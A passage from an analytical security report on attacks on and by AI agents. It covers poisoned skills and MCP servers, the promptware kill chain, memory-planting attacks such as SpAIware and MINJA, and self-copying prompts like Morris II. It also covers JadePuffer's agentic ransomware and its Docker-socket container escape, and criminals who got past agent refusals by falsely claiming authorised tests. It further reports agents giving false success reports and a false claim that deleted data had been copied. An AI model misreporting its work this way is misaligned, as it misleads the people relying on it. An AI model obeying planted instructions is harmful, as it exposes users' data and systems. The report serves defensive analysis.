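The MCP results need similar care. A vulnerable server has a flaw that an attacker could use, but its operator may not be malicious. Five of the 18 servers with suspicious descriptions appear to come from careless developers who mentioned other tools without realising that this could confuse a model. *Exposed by Design* reports a far higher rate of tool-poisoning findings, 11%, but its sample was small and came from servers exposed to the internet. A finding in an automated test is also weaker evidence than a confirmed attack.

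### What scanning and review miss

Nearly all skills in a registry are harmless, so even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. In a test on 200 skills, the tool by Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At the 0.16% share of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. A scanner that caught all 160 but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 5,150 alarms, of which about 3% would be correct.

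The tool did much better when scanning skills in the wild, where about two-thirds of those it flagged were malicious. The harmless skills in the 200-skill test were probably harder to classify than typical ones. The scan can't show how many malicious skills the tool missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

Scanners fail in different ways depending on how they work:

- Fixed rules catch known patterns but miss rewritten code and harmful instructions in ordinary English.
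- A language model can judge what the instructions mean, but the skill it is reading may contain instructions aimed at the scanner.
- A test run shows what the code does, unless the code recognises the test environment or waits until the test is over.

Guo and colleagues compared 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The best one caught 98.4% of the skills with malicious code but did much worse when the attack was in the instructions. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom on the full collection. When they counted only malicious skills from real attacks, its detection rate rose by 66 percentage points and it came first. ClawHub uses VirusTotal as part of its screening. The service is good at detecting the campaign that already happened, but it might miss a different kind of attack.

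The full collection is also biased. Guo and colleagues generated more than 80% of the malicious samples with a language model, including many attacks that criminals have rarely used. They also kept some malicious instructions that the test agent had noticed and refused. Their harmless set consists of ClawHub's most downloaded skills that passed its screening. Malicious skills had recently been among the most downloaded, so popularity is a weak sign of safety, and a few of the supposed false alarms may have been correct.

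Scanners can miss malicious MCP servers, and scanning can itself cause an infection. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that mcp-scan, one of two scanners tested, caught only four of 120 malicious servers built for the test. Mcp-scan also has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. A company that uses such a tool should run it on an isolated machine without real credentials.

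Human review can catch what scanners miss, but reviewers don't have time to check everything. The researchers who confirmed 76 malicious skills did not manage to check every skill their scanner had flagged. *SkillScreen* (2026) proposes scoring a skill's written instructions before use and sending only high-scoring skills to a person. It does not examine the bundled code, so an attacker could write harmless instructions and put the malicious behaviour in a script.

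An approved add-on may also change after the review. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days and found that rechecking only the entries with earlier changes missed too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text reviewed and regularly checking the whole registry. These measures protect users only if the registry text matches what the server sends to the agent. An operator can change the live tool without updating the registry, and the study did not observe live tools.

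### What signing and safer file formats prove

A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and the user's software checks the signature to confirm the file hasn't changed since. If the user also knows the key belongs to the publisher, the signature shows where the file came from, but not that it is harmless.

Attackers can get valid signatures. Help Net Security describes the TamperedChef campaign, in which criminals distributed working PDF editors and similar programs that also contained malware. They signed the programs with certificates obtained through shell companies in the United States. When an issuer revoked a certificate, they replaced it with one from another company. The Nx attackers used the stolen credential to publish under the project's real name, so they didn't need a false identity.

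Signing makes some attacks harder because someone who alters a file on a download server can't produce the original publisher's signature without the key. After an attack, a signature can also help investigators find other files by the same publisher.

Safer model formats address only attacks that run code when a model file is loaded, but they prevent these more completely than pickle scanners, which have to recognise which instructions are dangerous. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores a model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions for the loading program to carry out. A correctly written loader therefore cannot run an attacker's code just by reading the file.

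The safetensors format doesn't cover scripts that come with the model, and some models need such scripts to run. It also can't show whether someone trained the model to misbehave. Chu points to BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of eight ways to give a model a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so a valid safetensors file can contain it.

### Instructions that outlast a conversation

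Removing a malicious add-on may not remove its effects. It could have stolen credentials, installed a program or left instructions where the agent will read them again. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use the word "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware. They divide such attacks into seven stages:

1. The attacker's instructions enter the model's input.
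2. They get the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. They have the model find out what data and tools the agent has.
4. They stay in the agent's memory or files for later conversations.
5. They make the agent fetch new orders from the attacker.
6. They spread to other agents, applications or users.
7. The agent carries out the harmful action, such as sending out data or running malware.

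An attack can skip stages. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and found no attack with more than five stages. None of the three from 2023 had four or more, but seven of the twelve from 2024 did, as did fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026. These counts add up to 22, while the abstract gives a total of at least 21.

The trend is weaker evidence of growing danger than it looks. The paper covers prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to try. The stages are also easier to reach than those of an ordinary break-in. For instance, Brodt and colleagues call the second stage, overcoming a refusal, "privilege escalation", although the agent gains no new permissions. Most attacks include getting in, overcoming a refusal and doing harm, so when an attack has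 four stages instead of three, the addition is usually that its instructions persist or spread.

The main case in which someone lost money involved Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet in a public game. The organisers invited people to persuade it to hand over the money, and in November 2024 a participant got $47,000 this way. The case is therefore weak evidence about thefts from unwilling victims.

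Twelve of the 21 most recent attacks could persist. In the weaker form, the instructions sit in an email, document or calendar entry until a search brings them back into the model's input, so the attacker has to guess what the user will ask about. In the stronger form, the instructions get into the agent's long-term memory, which the harness adds to every conversation. A September 2024 demonstration called SpAIware used a web page to plant a memory in ChatGPT that made it leak data in later conversations. The next month, another demonstration planted a memory that made ChatGPT keep checking a GitHub page for new instructions, so the attacker could change its task at any time.

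Chu reports that an attack called MINJA, using only ordinary queries, planted false entries in an agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts. This figure covers only the planting; an entry affects the agent only if it comes up later and changes what the agent does. Chu also found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions, so developers can measure how often an agent obeys a malicious email when it first reads it but have no standard way to measure the email's effect on later sessions.

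Persistent instructions also complicate recovery. If a company restores an agent's memory from a backup made after the attack, it restores the attacker's instructions too. Unless the company knows when the memory changed and what added each entry, it may have to erase the whole memory, including the useful parts.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Instructions can also spread when one agent reads what another writes. Researchers demonstrated this in March 2024 with Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers built email assistants that saved incoming messages, searched them for relevant material and used it to draft new emails. They then wrote a message with three parts: text to overcome the model's refusals, an order to copy the message into the output, and a harmful task.

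When an assistant retrieved the message, it could copy the instructions into a reply, along with private information from its owner's mail. The recipient's assistant saved the reply and could then repeat the process. The attack worked without the recipient clicking a link or opening an attachment, but only if the assistant saved, retrieved and processed the message automatically.

The researchers ran the experiment in a closed system with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one set-up, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. For an infection to grow at that rate, each infected assistant would have to send more than five messages to vulnerable assistants, and so infect more than one on average, before someone removes the infection. If only a tenth of the owner's contacts used such an assistant, it would have to send more than 50 messages.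 This assumes that every message is equally likely to succeed and reaches a new assistant. In practice, people mostly write to the same few contacts, which would slow the spread.

Later experiments spread infections through channels other than email. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which instructions pass between cooperating agents that read each other's messages. AgentHopper, a December 2025 demonstration covered by Brodt and colleagues, spread between coding agents through shared code repositories. One agent changed a project's files, and other agents read the change when they worked on the same project. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an infection that spread between different agent products without human action, through files that the agents saved and later reread.

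All of these were demonstrations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that Morris II showed such spread is possible but was not found on public email systems. The malicious skills on ClawHub reached real users, but they did not copy themselves from agent to agent. Attackers had to upload them and wait for downloads.

A different experiment used a model to control a more traditional worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that looked for weaknesses in a test network, broke into machines and copied itself to them. In week-long runs, it spread to about 20 machines on average and produced up to seven generations of copies. It read public security notices to exploit three flaws that were disclosed after its model's training ended. The worm does not need its victims to use AI agents, so filters on agents' messages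 would not stop it. Patching the machines before the worm attacked them would protect them.

Brodt and colleagues describe a filter for prompts that copy themselves. It compares an agent's inputs with its outputs and blocks suspicious copies. The filter is easy to add and doesn't interfere with normal work. However, it acts only after an agent has taken in the prompt, and defenders have to update it as attackers find new ways to disguise the copies. It also doesn't stop an agent from leaking its owner's files if the agent doesn't pass the prompt on.

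## AI servers as a way in and as a target: the JadePuffer attacks

An attacker can gain an AI application's access without fooling its model. Many companies build and run agents on servers, and a flaw in the server software can let an intruder run code there directly. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published two reports on attacks of this kind by an operator it named JadePuffer, which used its own AI agent to carry them out.

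### Why AI servers attract attackers

Both attacks began on a server running Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. Developers use it to connect a model to databases, file stores and online services, and the server needs a credential for nearly everything it connects to. Clark (2026), who directs Sysdig's threat research and wrote both reports, says in *JADEPUFFER* that Langflow servers often hold keys to AI providers and cloud accounts, and people often set them up quickly and without network controls.

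The flaw that JadePuffer used, CVE-2025-3248, lets anyone who can reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Langflow's developers fixed it in April 2025, according to ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, but the server JadePuffer attacked was still running an old version more than a year later. Even owners who update have little time to do so, since attackers exploited a newer flaw in March 2026 within 20 hours, according to VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*.

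Keys from one such server can open many other services. VPN Central's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes an intruder who took Amazon cloud keys from a Langflow target and tried them on storage, computing and account management services. The intruder also tried Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, probably to use models at the victim's expense, which can let an attacker run an attacking agent for almost nothing.

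Like Langflow, the AI application platform Flowise has been a target. The security company Sekoia set up a decoy Flowise server, and an attacker stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent.

### The first attack: 1,342 configuration items

The first attack involved the Langflow server and a separate production server, which was the real target. The production server ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program from Alibaba that stores the settings other programs need.

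The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code through the Langflow flaw over the whole operation. It searched the server for AI and cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied the contents of Langflow's database. It then found an internal file store that still had its default username and password, and took a file of credentials from it. To keep its access, it added a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

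On the production server, the agent logged in to the database as its administrator. Clark doesn't know where the password came from, and Sysdig did not see the agent steal it. The database accepted connections from the internet, so anyone with the password could log in from anywhere.

The agent tried several ways to take over Nacos. It used a login bypass known since 2021 and tried to forge a login token with Nacos's default signing key, which has been public since 2020. It also used its database access to add an administrator account. The first login with the new account failed, probably because a missing component had left the stored password blank. Thirty-one seconds later, the agent sent a program that deleted the account and created it again by a different method. The login worked 11 seconds after that.

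Next, the agent spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database into the machine running it. It then made an encrypted copy of the Nacos settings, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in the database. Two minutes later it replaced the note with one that gave the number of encrypted items as 1,342.

The program generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying. This may be slightly too strong. The agent must have received the output of at least some of its programs to correct them, so the operator's logs could still contain the key, though a victim could hardly count on that.

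The agent then deleted whole databases. It claimed in a code comment that it had already copied the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. A victim who paid to recover the databases might have paid for data that no longer existed.

### The second attack: a program aimed at AI models

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow server after the first report appeared. The old flaw was still exploitable, and the agent again collected credentials and tried them on internal databases.

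This time it also found a way to control the host, the machine that Langflow was running on. Langflow was in a container, which isolates an application but shares the host's operating system. Docker, the software that manages containers, accepts commands from other programs through a control socket. Any program that can use the socket can have Docker start a new container with full access to the host. Langflow doesn't need this socket, but its container had access to it.

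The agent tried to download a ransomware program and failed. The download may have failed because the agent requested the wrong name, as Sysdig later found the program on the attacker's server under a slightly different one. The agent then wrote and revised a series of scripts, and Clark reports that it had a working escape to the host after 5 minutes and 24 seconds. The final script was supposed to copy the ransomware to the host, run a trial scan, encrypt the files and count the results.

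It isn't clear how much of this worked. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the evidence shows an attempt to encrypt files but not how many were encrypted, and Sysdig did not publish the count. The script was meant to copy the ransomware from the Langflow container, where the download had just failed, and Clark doesn't explain how the ransomware got into the container. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) says that the deployment succeeded on the second attempt, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

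Sysdig calls the program ENCFORGE. It encrypts about 180 types of file, and Clark lists 22 used for models, training data and the indexes that AI applications search. One is Safetensors, a format that protects against hidden code but not against encryption by an attacker.

Most of the 180 file types have other uses, and the code contains functions for shutting down Outlook and Word, so ENCFORGE could damage an ordinary office too. But its built-in help includes a suggestion to add two more kinds of model file to the list, which an author targeting only office documents would have no reason to include.

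ENCFORGE also fixes the mistake with the key by encrypting each run's key with the attacker's public key, so that only the matching private key can recover it. A victim who pays could therefore get the files back, if the attacker cooperates. The program has no networking code, so it can't steal data by itself, and Sysdig saw no sign of stolen files in this session. Good backups would undo much more of the harm here than in most of Mandiant's 2025 cases, where the attackers also took data. The company would still have to replace every credential on the server.

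The two attacks share an extortion email address and a source IP address, which suggests that the same operator ran both. A copycat could have taken both addresses from the first report, but would gain nothing by directing victims to someone else's mailbox. ZeroFox infers that the operator can develop new tools in about three weeks. But that is roughly the time between Sysdig's two reports, and the operator may have had ENCFORGE before the first attack.

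### What it costs to lose a model

Clark estimates that it would cost $75,000 to $500,000 to rebuild one fine-tuned production model, which is an existing model that a company has trained further for its own purposes. The estimate covers cloud computing for several training runs and the engineers' time, but he doesn't show the calculation.

The total could be higher for a company that keeps several models on the same storage, because one run of ENCFORGE could encrypt them all. If the training data is stored there too, the company has to reconstruct it before retraining any models or rebuilding the search indexes.

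These costs assume that the company has no usable copy of the model. A model is a set of files, which a company can back up like any others. Clark writes that companies often can't restore encrypted models from backups, but he also recommends keeping offline copies. A company with a month-old copy loses only a month of training. A company that uses a public model unchanged can download it again.

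ZeroFox thinks other ransomware operators will probably start targeting models because they are valuable, hard to reconstruct and often poorly backed up. It gives no figures for how many companies lack backups, and JadePuffer is its only example so far.

### Testing the claim of "first agentic ransomware"

Sysdig describes the first attack as the first documented case of agentic ransomware, in which a language model ran the whole extortion operation. Part of the evidence is that the code was full of comments explaining the purpose of each step, including which databases were most worth deleting. Models annotate throwaway code like this by default, while people rarely do. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't rule out a person directing the attack, since someone using a coding agent would get the same comments.

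The speed of the corrections is stronger evidence. Hardly anyone could read a failed login, work out the cause and write 15 lines of new code in 31 seconds. The agent recovered from other errors in the same way. For example, when an attempt to delete a database failed, the next program removed the specific obstacle. A person could have been watching, but probably wasn't writing the fixes.

Clark also reports that, in sessions weeks apart, the agent read ordinary text on the target and did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. He doesn't disclose the text or the action, so outsiders can't check this. If he is right, defenders may be able to mislead an attacker's agent by planting text for it, much as attackers do to other people's agents.

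Clark leaves open whether the operator owns the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. The address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would go to a stranger. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the operator may own it.

Early coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. The Decoder wrote that no human appeared to be at the controls. According to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark has since clarified that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chose the victim. Silicon Canals relays a similar account from TechCrunch. The Langflow flaw requires no password, so the credentials were probably for the production database. If so, a person gave the agent its access to the main target.

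JadePuffer may be the first publicly reported extortion attempt outside a laboratory in which an agent went from break-in to ransom note without a person directing each step. PromptLock, which looked like the first AI-powered ransomware in 2025, turned out to be a research project at New York University. Tom's Hardware reports that a complete attack with it used about $0.70 worth of a commercial model. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an earlier break-in run by an agent, which Sysdig saw on 29 May 2026. The agent got out of a container through a Docker socket, but the published summary mentions no ransom. ZeroFox cites an earlier extortion campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in August 2025, in which an attacker used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, with a person directing the work throughout.

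It was also poor extortion, at least the first time, since the operator probably couldn't have returned the data. ZeroFox considers the code autonomous agents currently write unreliable and likely to result in broken ransom demands. The security company Expel gave its view in the title of *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026). That seems about right for a single operator who relied on old flaws and default passwords. But an attack of this kind can destroy a company's data even if the attacker is never paid.

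### One company's account and a possible decoy

Nearly everything known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig, which sells software for detecting such attacks. Other companies' reports mostly repeat its findings. WatchGuard, for instance, added an "agentic" category to its *Ransomware* tracker for the case and lists the encryption as AES-256, as stated in the ransom note, although Clark had pointed out that MySQL uses a weaker setting by default. The Hacker News asked Sysdig how large the campaign was and how sure it was of the attribution, but had received no reply by publication. Sysdig did release ENCFORGE's digital fingerprints and a detection rule, so other companies can search for the program.

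Sysdig doesn't say whether the Langflow server belonged to a real company, but several details suggest it was a decoy. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file "inside the jail", where the system logged it as a captured artifact. He calls the text that the agent understood "planted". The server still had its old flaw after Sysdig had published a report about it, although a real customer would presumably have fixed the flaw. Sysdig also runs decoy Langflow servers, and VPN Central's report on the March flaw draws on observations from them.

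None of this is proof, and ZeroFox treats the server as part of a real victim's network. The production server in the first attack seems more likely to be real, because Clark describes it as a separate victim and removes the names of its databases.

If the Langflow server was a decoy, the reports are still good evidence of how the agent behaves, perhaps better than a real victim could provide, because a decoy can record every command. They would be much weaker evidence of harm, because the credentials from the server would have been bait, the exposed Docker socket may have been too, and ENCFORGE may never have encrypted a model that anyone needed.

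### Which access limit would have broken each stage

The table is this report's analysis. Some of the limits in it follow Clark's recommendations, but he reports no tests of them against these attacks. The limits apply to the victim's servers and accounts because a victim can't set rules for an attacker's agent. Updating Langflow would have closed the entry point both times, but an update fixes a flaw rather than restricting access.

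Limits on the Langflow server alone would probably not have saved the production database, which needed its own access limits. The operator had the database password and could have connected from another machine.

| Stage | Access limit that would have broken it | How an attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks: entering through Langflow | Accept connections only from the company's own network | Start from an employee's infected computer |
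| Both attacks: stealing keys from the server | Keep keys in a separate service and issue short-lived ones for each task | Use a key while it is still valid |
| First attack: reading the internal file store | Let Langflow's account open only the folders it needs | Find credentials in a permitted folder |
| First attack: contacting the attacker every 30 minutes | Allow outgoing connections only to approved addresses (egress control) | Keep sending commands in through the Langflow flaw |
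| First attack: logging in to the production database | Accept administrator logins only from named internal machines | Take over one of those machines |
| First attack: using the new Nacos administrator account | Let only internal services contact Nacos | Change the settings directly in the database |
| First attack: encrypting settings and deleting databases | Give accounts that connect remotely no right to change or delete this data | Steal the credential of an account that has the right |
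| Second attack: trying stolen credentials on internal services | Let Langflow contact only the services its applications use | Misuse one of those services |
| Second attack: escaping from the container | Remove the container's access to the Docker socket | Exploit a flaw in the sandbox itself |
| Second attack: encrypting models | Store models on another machine that gives the server read-only access | Break into the storage machine |

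The last row differs from Clark's recommendation to restrict who can open the model folders on the server. That restriction would stop an intruder confined to Langflow's account, but an intruder who has escaped the container and fully controls the host can override it.

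## Ransomware groups that use AI agents

JadePuffer's operator seems to have let an agent work alone for most of an attack. Established ransomware groups have been more cautious. In three cases from 2026, attackers linked to Aur0ra, 3AM and Rhysida appear to have used AI for repetitive work, while people kept control of the overall attack. All three groups work with affiliates, outside criminals who carry out attacks with the group's software for a share of the ransom.

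| Case | What the AI did | What people kept | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aur0ra | Mapped networks, looked for passwords, moved between machines | Breaking in, choosing targets, deploying the ransomware | Files and chat logs from the agent |
| 3AM | Probably wrote and corrected commands | Probably chose each task | Time between commands |
| Rhysida affiliate | Gathered information, built tools, kept records between sessions | Targeting, scope, sensitive actions | Agent files on an exposed server |

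### What the attackers delegated

The Aur0ra operators worked through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* describes files that Sophos recovered in late August. Operators gave the agents a target, a goal and working logins for the victim's private network. The agents then searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords and moved between machines with little further direction. In some networks they gained administrator access to the domain, the system that manages a company's Windows accounts and computers. Three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

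The operators told the agents that the intrusions were authorised security tests. According to Mediafax's *Hackeri vorbitori de rusă au păcălit un agent AI să-i ajute*, which relays a Reuters investigation, the agent refused some requests, so the operators restarted the conversation and repeated the claim. A model can't verify from a conversation whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, and real testers make similar requests. The operators could also choose among models from several companies.

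The agents' contribution is hard to determine. CloudSEK's *Caught in 4K* describes one Aur0ra affiliate who compromised more than 20 organisations between April and July 2026 and gained deep access to 17 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) reports that another security company, Gambit Security, found that the attackers had used Cursor's agent against 10 victims. Both companies apparently worked from the same exposed server, so the affiliate may have attacked about half of the victims without an agent. The affiliate also followed the same sequence of steps every time and relied mostly on published attack code, which suggests they could have carried out the attacks without an agent. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimates that the agent made the attackers 30% to 50% faster, which at the upper end would shorten a three-day job to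 two days.

The 3AM attack hit a group of UK schools with linked networks. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Bitdefender, which couldn't find out how the attacker got in. The first recorded activity, on 10 September, was the theft of credentials from the backup system. Over the next nine days the attacker created two administrator accounts, stole 40 financial files and linked three separate domains so that one account worked in all of them. The attacker reached 50 machines and encrypted 37. Bitdefender thinks a model helped link the domains, a fiddly job that fails if one setting is wrong.

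The Rhysida affiliate used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that CloudSEK found the agent's saved sessions and project files on a server the affiliate had left open to the internet. These files let a new session continue where an earlier one had stopped. The operation had victims in Brazil, Europe, India, Indonesia and the United States. The server also held data stolen from schools and healthcare organisations, though it isn't clear how much the agent contributed to those thefts.

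The groups had good reasons to handle the final step, encryption, themselves. Encryption alerts the victim and is hard to undo, and a mistake can cost the attacker the ransom, as JadePuffer's lost key probably would have. A group that already has a working encryption program also gains little from having an agent run it.

### How investigators recognised AI

Chat logs and session files are the strongest evidence because they record what people asked for and what the agent tried. Investigators had them for Aur0ra and Rhysida only because the attackers were careless with their own servers.

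Bitdefender had to infer 3AM's use of AI from the timing of commands. The attacker sent a command to another machine and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker then sent a slightly corrected version after 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite for a different tool after another 47. Nine more retries came after delays of 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of how much the command changed. The attacker took minutes to move on to a new task. Bitdefender concludes that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries, because someone typing by hand would need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction.

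The timing is decent evidence that a model wrote the commands, but it doesn't show that an agent ran them. A person who pasted each error message into a chatbot and copied back the answer could have kept about the same pace. JadePuffer's agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds without anyone copying anything. The difference matters for predicting scale, because an attacker who has to copy every command can't run many attacks at once.

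The style of recovered scripts is weaker evidence of an AI agent. Investigators at the security company Northwave suspected AI partly because scripts looked AI-generated and had comments about a "pentest" (an authorised test break-in), but a person could have had a chatbot write such scripts weeks before the attack.

Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace in security records, so attackers probably use it more than any company can prove. In the year to June 2026, Sophos tagged 86 cases from its monitoring service for AI involvement and confirmed 34 after review, a small number for a company that investigates thousands of incidents a year. Its categories also include ordinary malware disguised as AI software, so attackers may not have used AI themselves in all 34 confirmed cases.

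### A dozen agents building and testing malware

Attackers also use agents before an attack begins. In May 2026 Sophos found an operator with about a dozen agents that wrote malware and tested it against security products. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* explains that the operator's device had appeared under a Sophos customer's account, where its tests set off alerts.

One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. Another ran the tests, and the rest did jobs such as setting up virtual machines and writing documentation. The agents read published security research, picked out techniques, tried them in the test environment and reported the results. One virtual machine had no security product, so the operator could compare results with and without one. People reviewed the results and directed the next round.

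The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of work to days. It has linked the operator to later ransomware attacks and data theft. The operator may belong to the group behind Aur0ra. Sophos believes that this group also used AI to test its tools against security products.

The agents first reported many failures, then almost universal success. The recorded test output didn't fully support the later claims, and Sophos doesn't know why. The estimated reduction from weeks to days therefore reflects how quickly the operator completed rounds of testing, and producing working malware may have taken longer. An attacker who believes an agent's false success report may use a program that the victim's security software catches.

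Sophos found no evidence of a language model inside the finished malware. Even the part of the system that looked most autonomous, a panel for exploring company networks, chose its next step from a fixed list without using a model. Investigators therefore can't assume that AI is behind an attack because it adapts quickly.

### Ransomware 3.0, a prototype that writes its own code

A 2025 experiment at New York University put a model in charge of encrypting files, a step that Aur0ra's operators kept for themselves. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, describe what appears to be the research project behind PromptLock. Their program contains written requests to a model instead of finished malicious code. The model writes the code during the attack, in four phases:

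1. It collects details about the computer and lists the user's files.
2. It picks out files that look sensitive and tries to read them.
3. It decides whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, and writes code to do so.
4. It writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own data.

After most pieces of code run, the program sends the output back to the model to check whether the code worked. If it didn't, the model uses the feedback to try again. The model wrote different code every time, which makes the code harder for antivirus software to recognise.

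Raz and colleagues tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each machine, they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, each containing ten sensitive files. The larger model identified 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%, but both found fewer than half on the controller, where important files are less obviously private. Encryption succeeded in 85% of runs and destruction in 95%. Theft succeeded in either 60% or 65%, because the paper's figures are inconsistent.

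Refusals slowed the attack but did not stop it. The larger model often refused to write code to display private files, and on the company server this step succeeded in only one run in ten. The program could still encrypt the files because it already had their names. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. It implemented the intended encryption method correctly in only one of the eight runs where encryption otherwise succeeded. An attacker could work around most of its errors when decrypting, but a few could have made the files unrecoverable.

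Raz and colleagues also argue that such an attack is hard to notice because it causes no burst of disk activity. They examined this in detail in one run, in which the program encrypted only nine files. Criminals who want to stop a company from working need to encrypt far more, and the disk activity would be harder to hide.

The prototype begins with its program already running on the victim's computer. It can't gain higher privileges or spread to other machines, tasks that Aur0ra's operators gave to agents. It also needs a connection to its model throughout the attack, so a company could cut it off by restricting outgoing connections. Malware could avoid this by carrying its own model, but the security company Recorded Future, cited by Sophos, had found no confirmed example.

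### A new threat or a faster old one

The security company NCC Group treats largely autonomous ransomware as a serious change. In its July report, summarised in Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), it uses JadePuffer as the main example and warns that such attacks could be easier to scale and harder to contain. Raz and colleagues raise the same concern on economic grounds, arguing that if a model replaces skilled staff, criminals can profit from victims who were previously too small to be worth the effort.

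Other specialists see these as familiar attacks carried out faster. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says that AI has a big effect on the speed and scale of attacks but doesn't fundamentally change what attackers do. John Bambenek, a security consultant, stresses that JadePuffer used a flaw that was already public. The security company GuidePoint, which Sophos also cites, considers fears of fully autonomous "ransom-bots" overstated.

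Both sides accept that the techniques are mostly old, but they disagree about whether cheaper and faster attacks change who becomes a victim and which defences work. Clark, who investigated JadePuffer for Sysdig, agrees that its techniques weren't new, but expects agents to make it almost free to try every known flaw on every exposed system. A small organisation with an old, unpatched server would then lose any protection it had from being of little interest to attackers. This shift towards smaller victims is plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

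AI seems to shorten individual steps of an attack, but the 3AM attack still took nine days from the first recorded activity to encryption. A security team that noticed the stolen backup credentials on the first day would have had more than a week to respond. CloudSEK found that the Aur0ra affiliate's victims appeared on the leak site about two weeks to two months after the recorded access.

Companies have much less time than before to fix newly disclosed flaws. Sophos cites one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours after someone published demonstration code, and another that they exploited within 36 hours of disclosure. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut its patching deadline for the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because of AI, but even that would have been too late in both cases. The attackers may not have used AI, since people can also exploit a published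 flaw within a day.

Sophos still recommends patching internet-facing devices, using login methods that resist phishing and responding quickly to alerts. This advice fits the Aur0ra and 3AM cases. Aur0ra's agents started with logins that people had obtained for them, and a stolen password would have been much less useful if each login had also required a physical security key. The 3AM attacker reached 50 machines from a machine that the schools' security staff didn't manage. Bitdefender recommends security software on every machine, separate administrator accounts for each domain and limits on remote commands.

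An agent's retries may help defenders, because each failed command is another chance to notice the attack. Wisniewski calls such attacks "noisy, but fast" and says that monitoring alone isn't enough, so companies need people or systems able to react at any hour. On the present evidence, he and Bambenek are right about which defences to use, but an organisation that has relied on being too small to attack now has more reason to adopt them. The advice comes from companies that sell security products and services, and is based on their casework, not on tests that compare how the same defences perform against agents and human attackers.

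### What the victim counts show

NCC Group counted 1,049 claimed ransomware attacks in October 2026, up 23% from September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. NCC Group linked the rise to attackers using AI to find software flaws and ways to combine them. This is an inference, because a count of claimed victims doesn't show how the attackers got in or what tools they used.

Ransomware attacks normally rise in October. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2024) reports a 19% rise that October, to 486 attacks, and NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2025) reports a 41% rise a year later, to 594. The company's head of threat intelligence, quoted by SecurityBrief UK, attributed the 2025 increase to the season and the arrival of new groups. The same factors could explain the 2026 increase. N0n, a group first seen in September, claimed 133 victims in October and could alone account for much of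 the rise.

The count was 77% higher than in the previous October. But NCC Group's *Annual Cyber Threat Intelligence 2025* (2026) reports that attacks had already increased by 50% in 2025, so rapid growth began before the three cases described here.

Monthly totals also depend on when criminals publish their claims. February 2025 had 1,099 attacks, more than October 2026, because the group Cl0p listed many victims at once, according to NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2026). Groups can also invent or exaggerate claims, and many real victims never appear on a leak site. Only about one in five of the organisations that CloudSEK traced to the Aur0ra affiliate had appeared on one.

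## Permission rules for each action an agent takes

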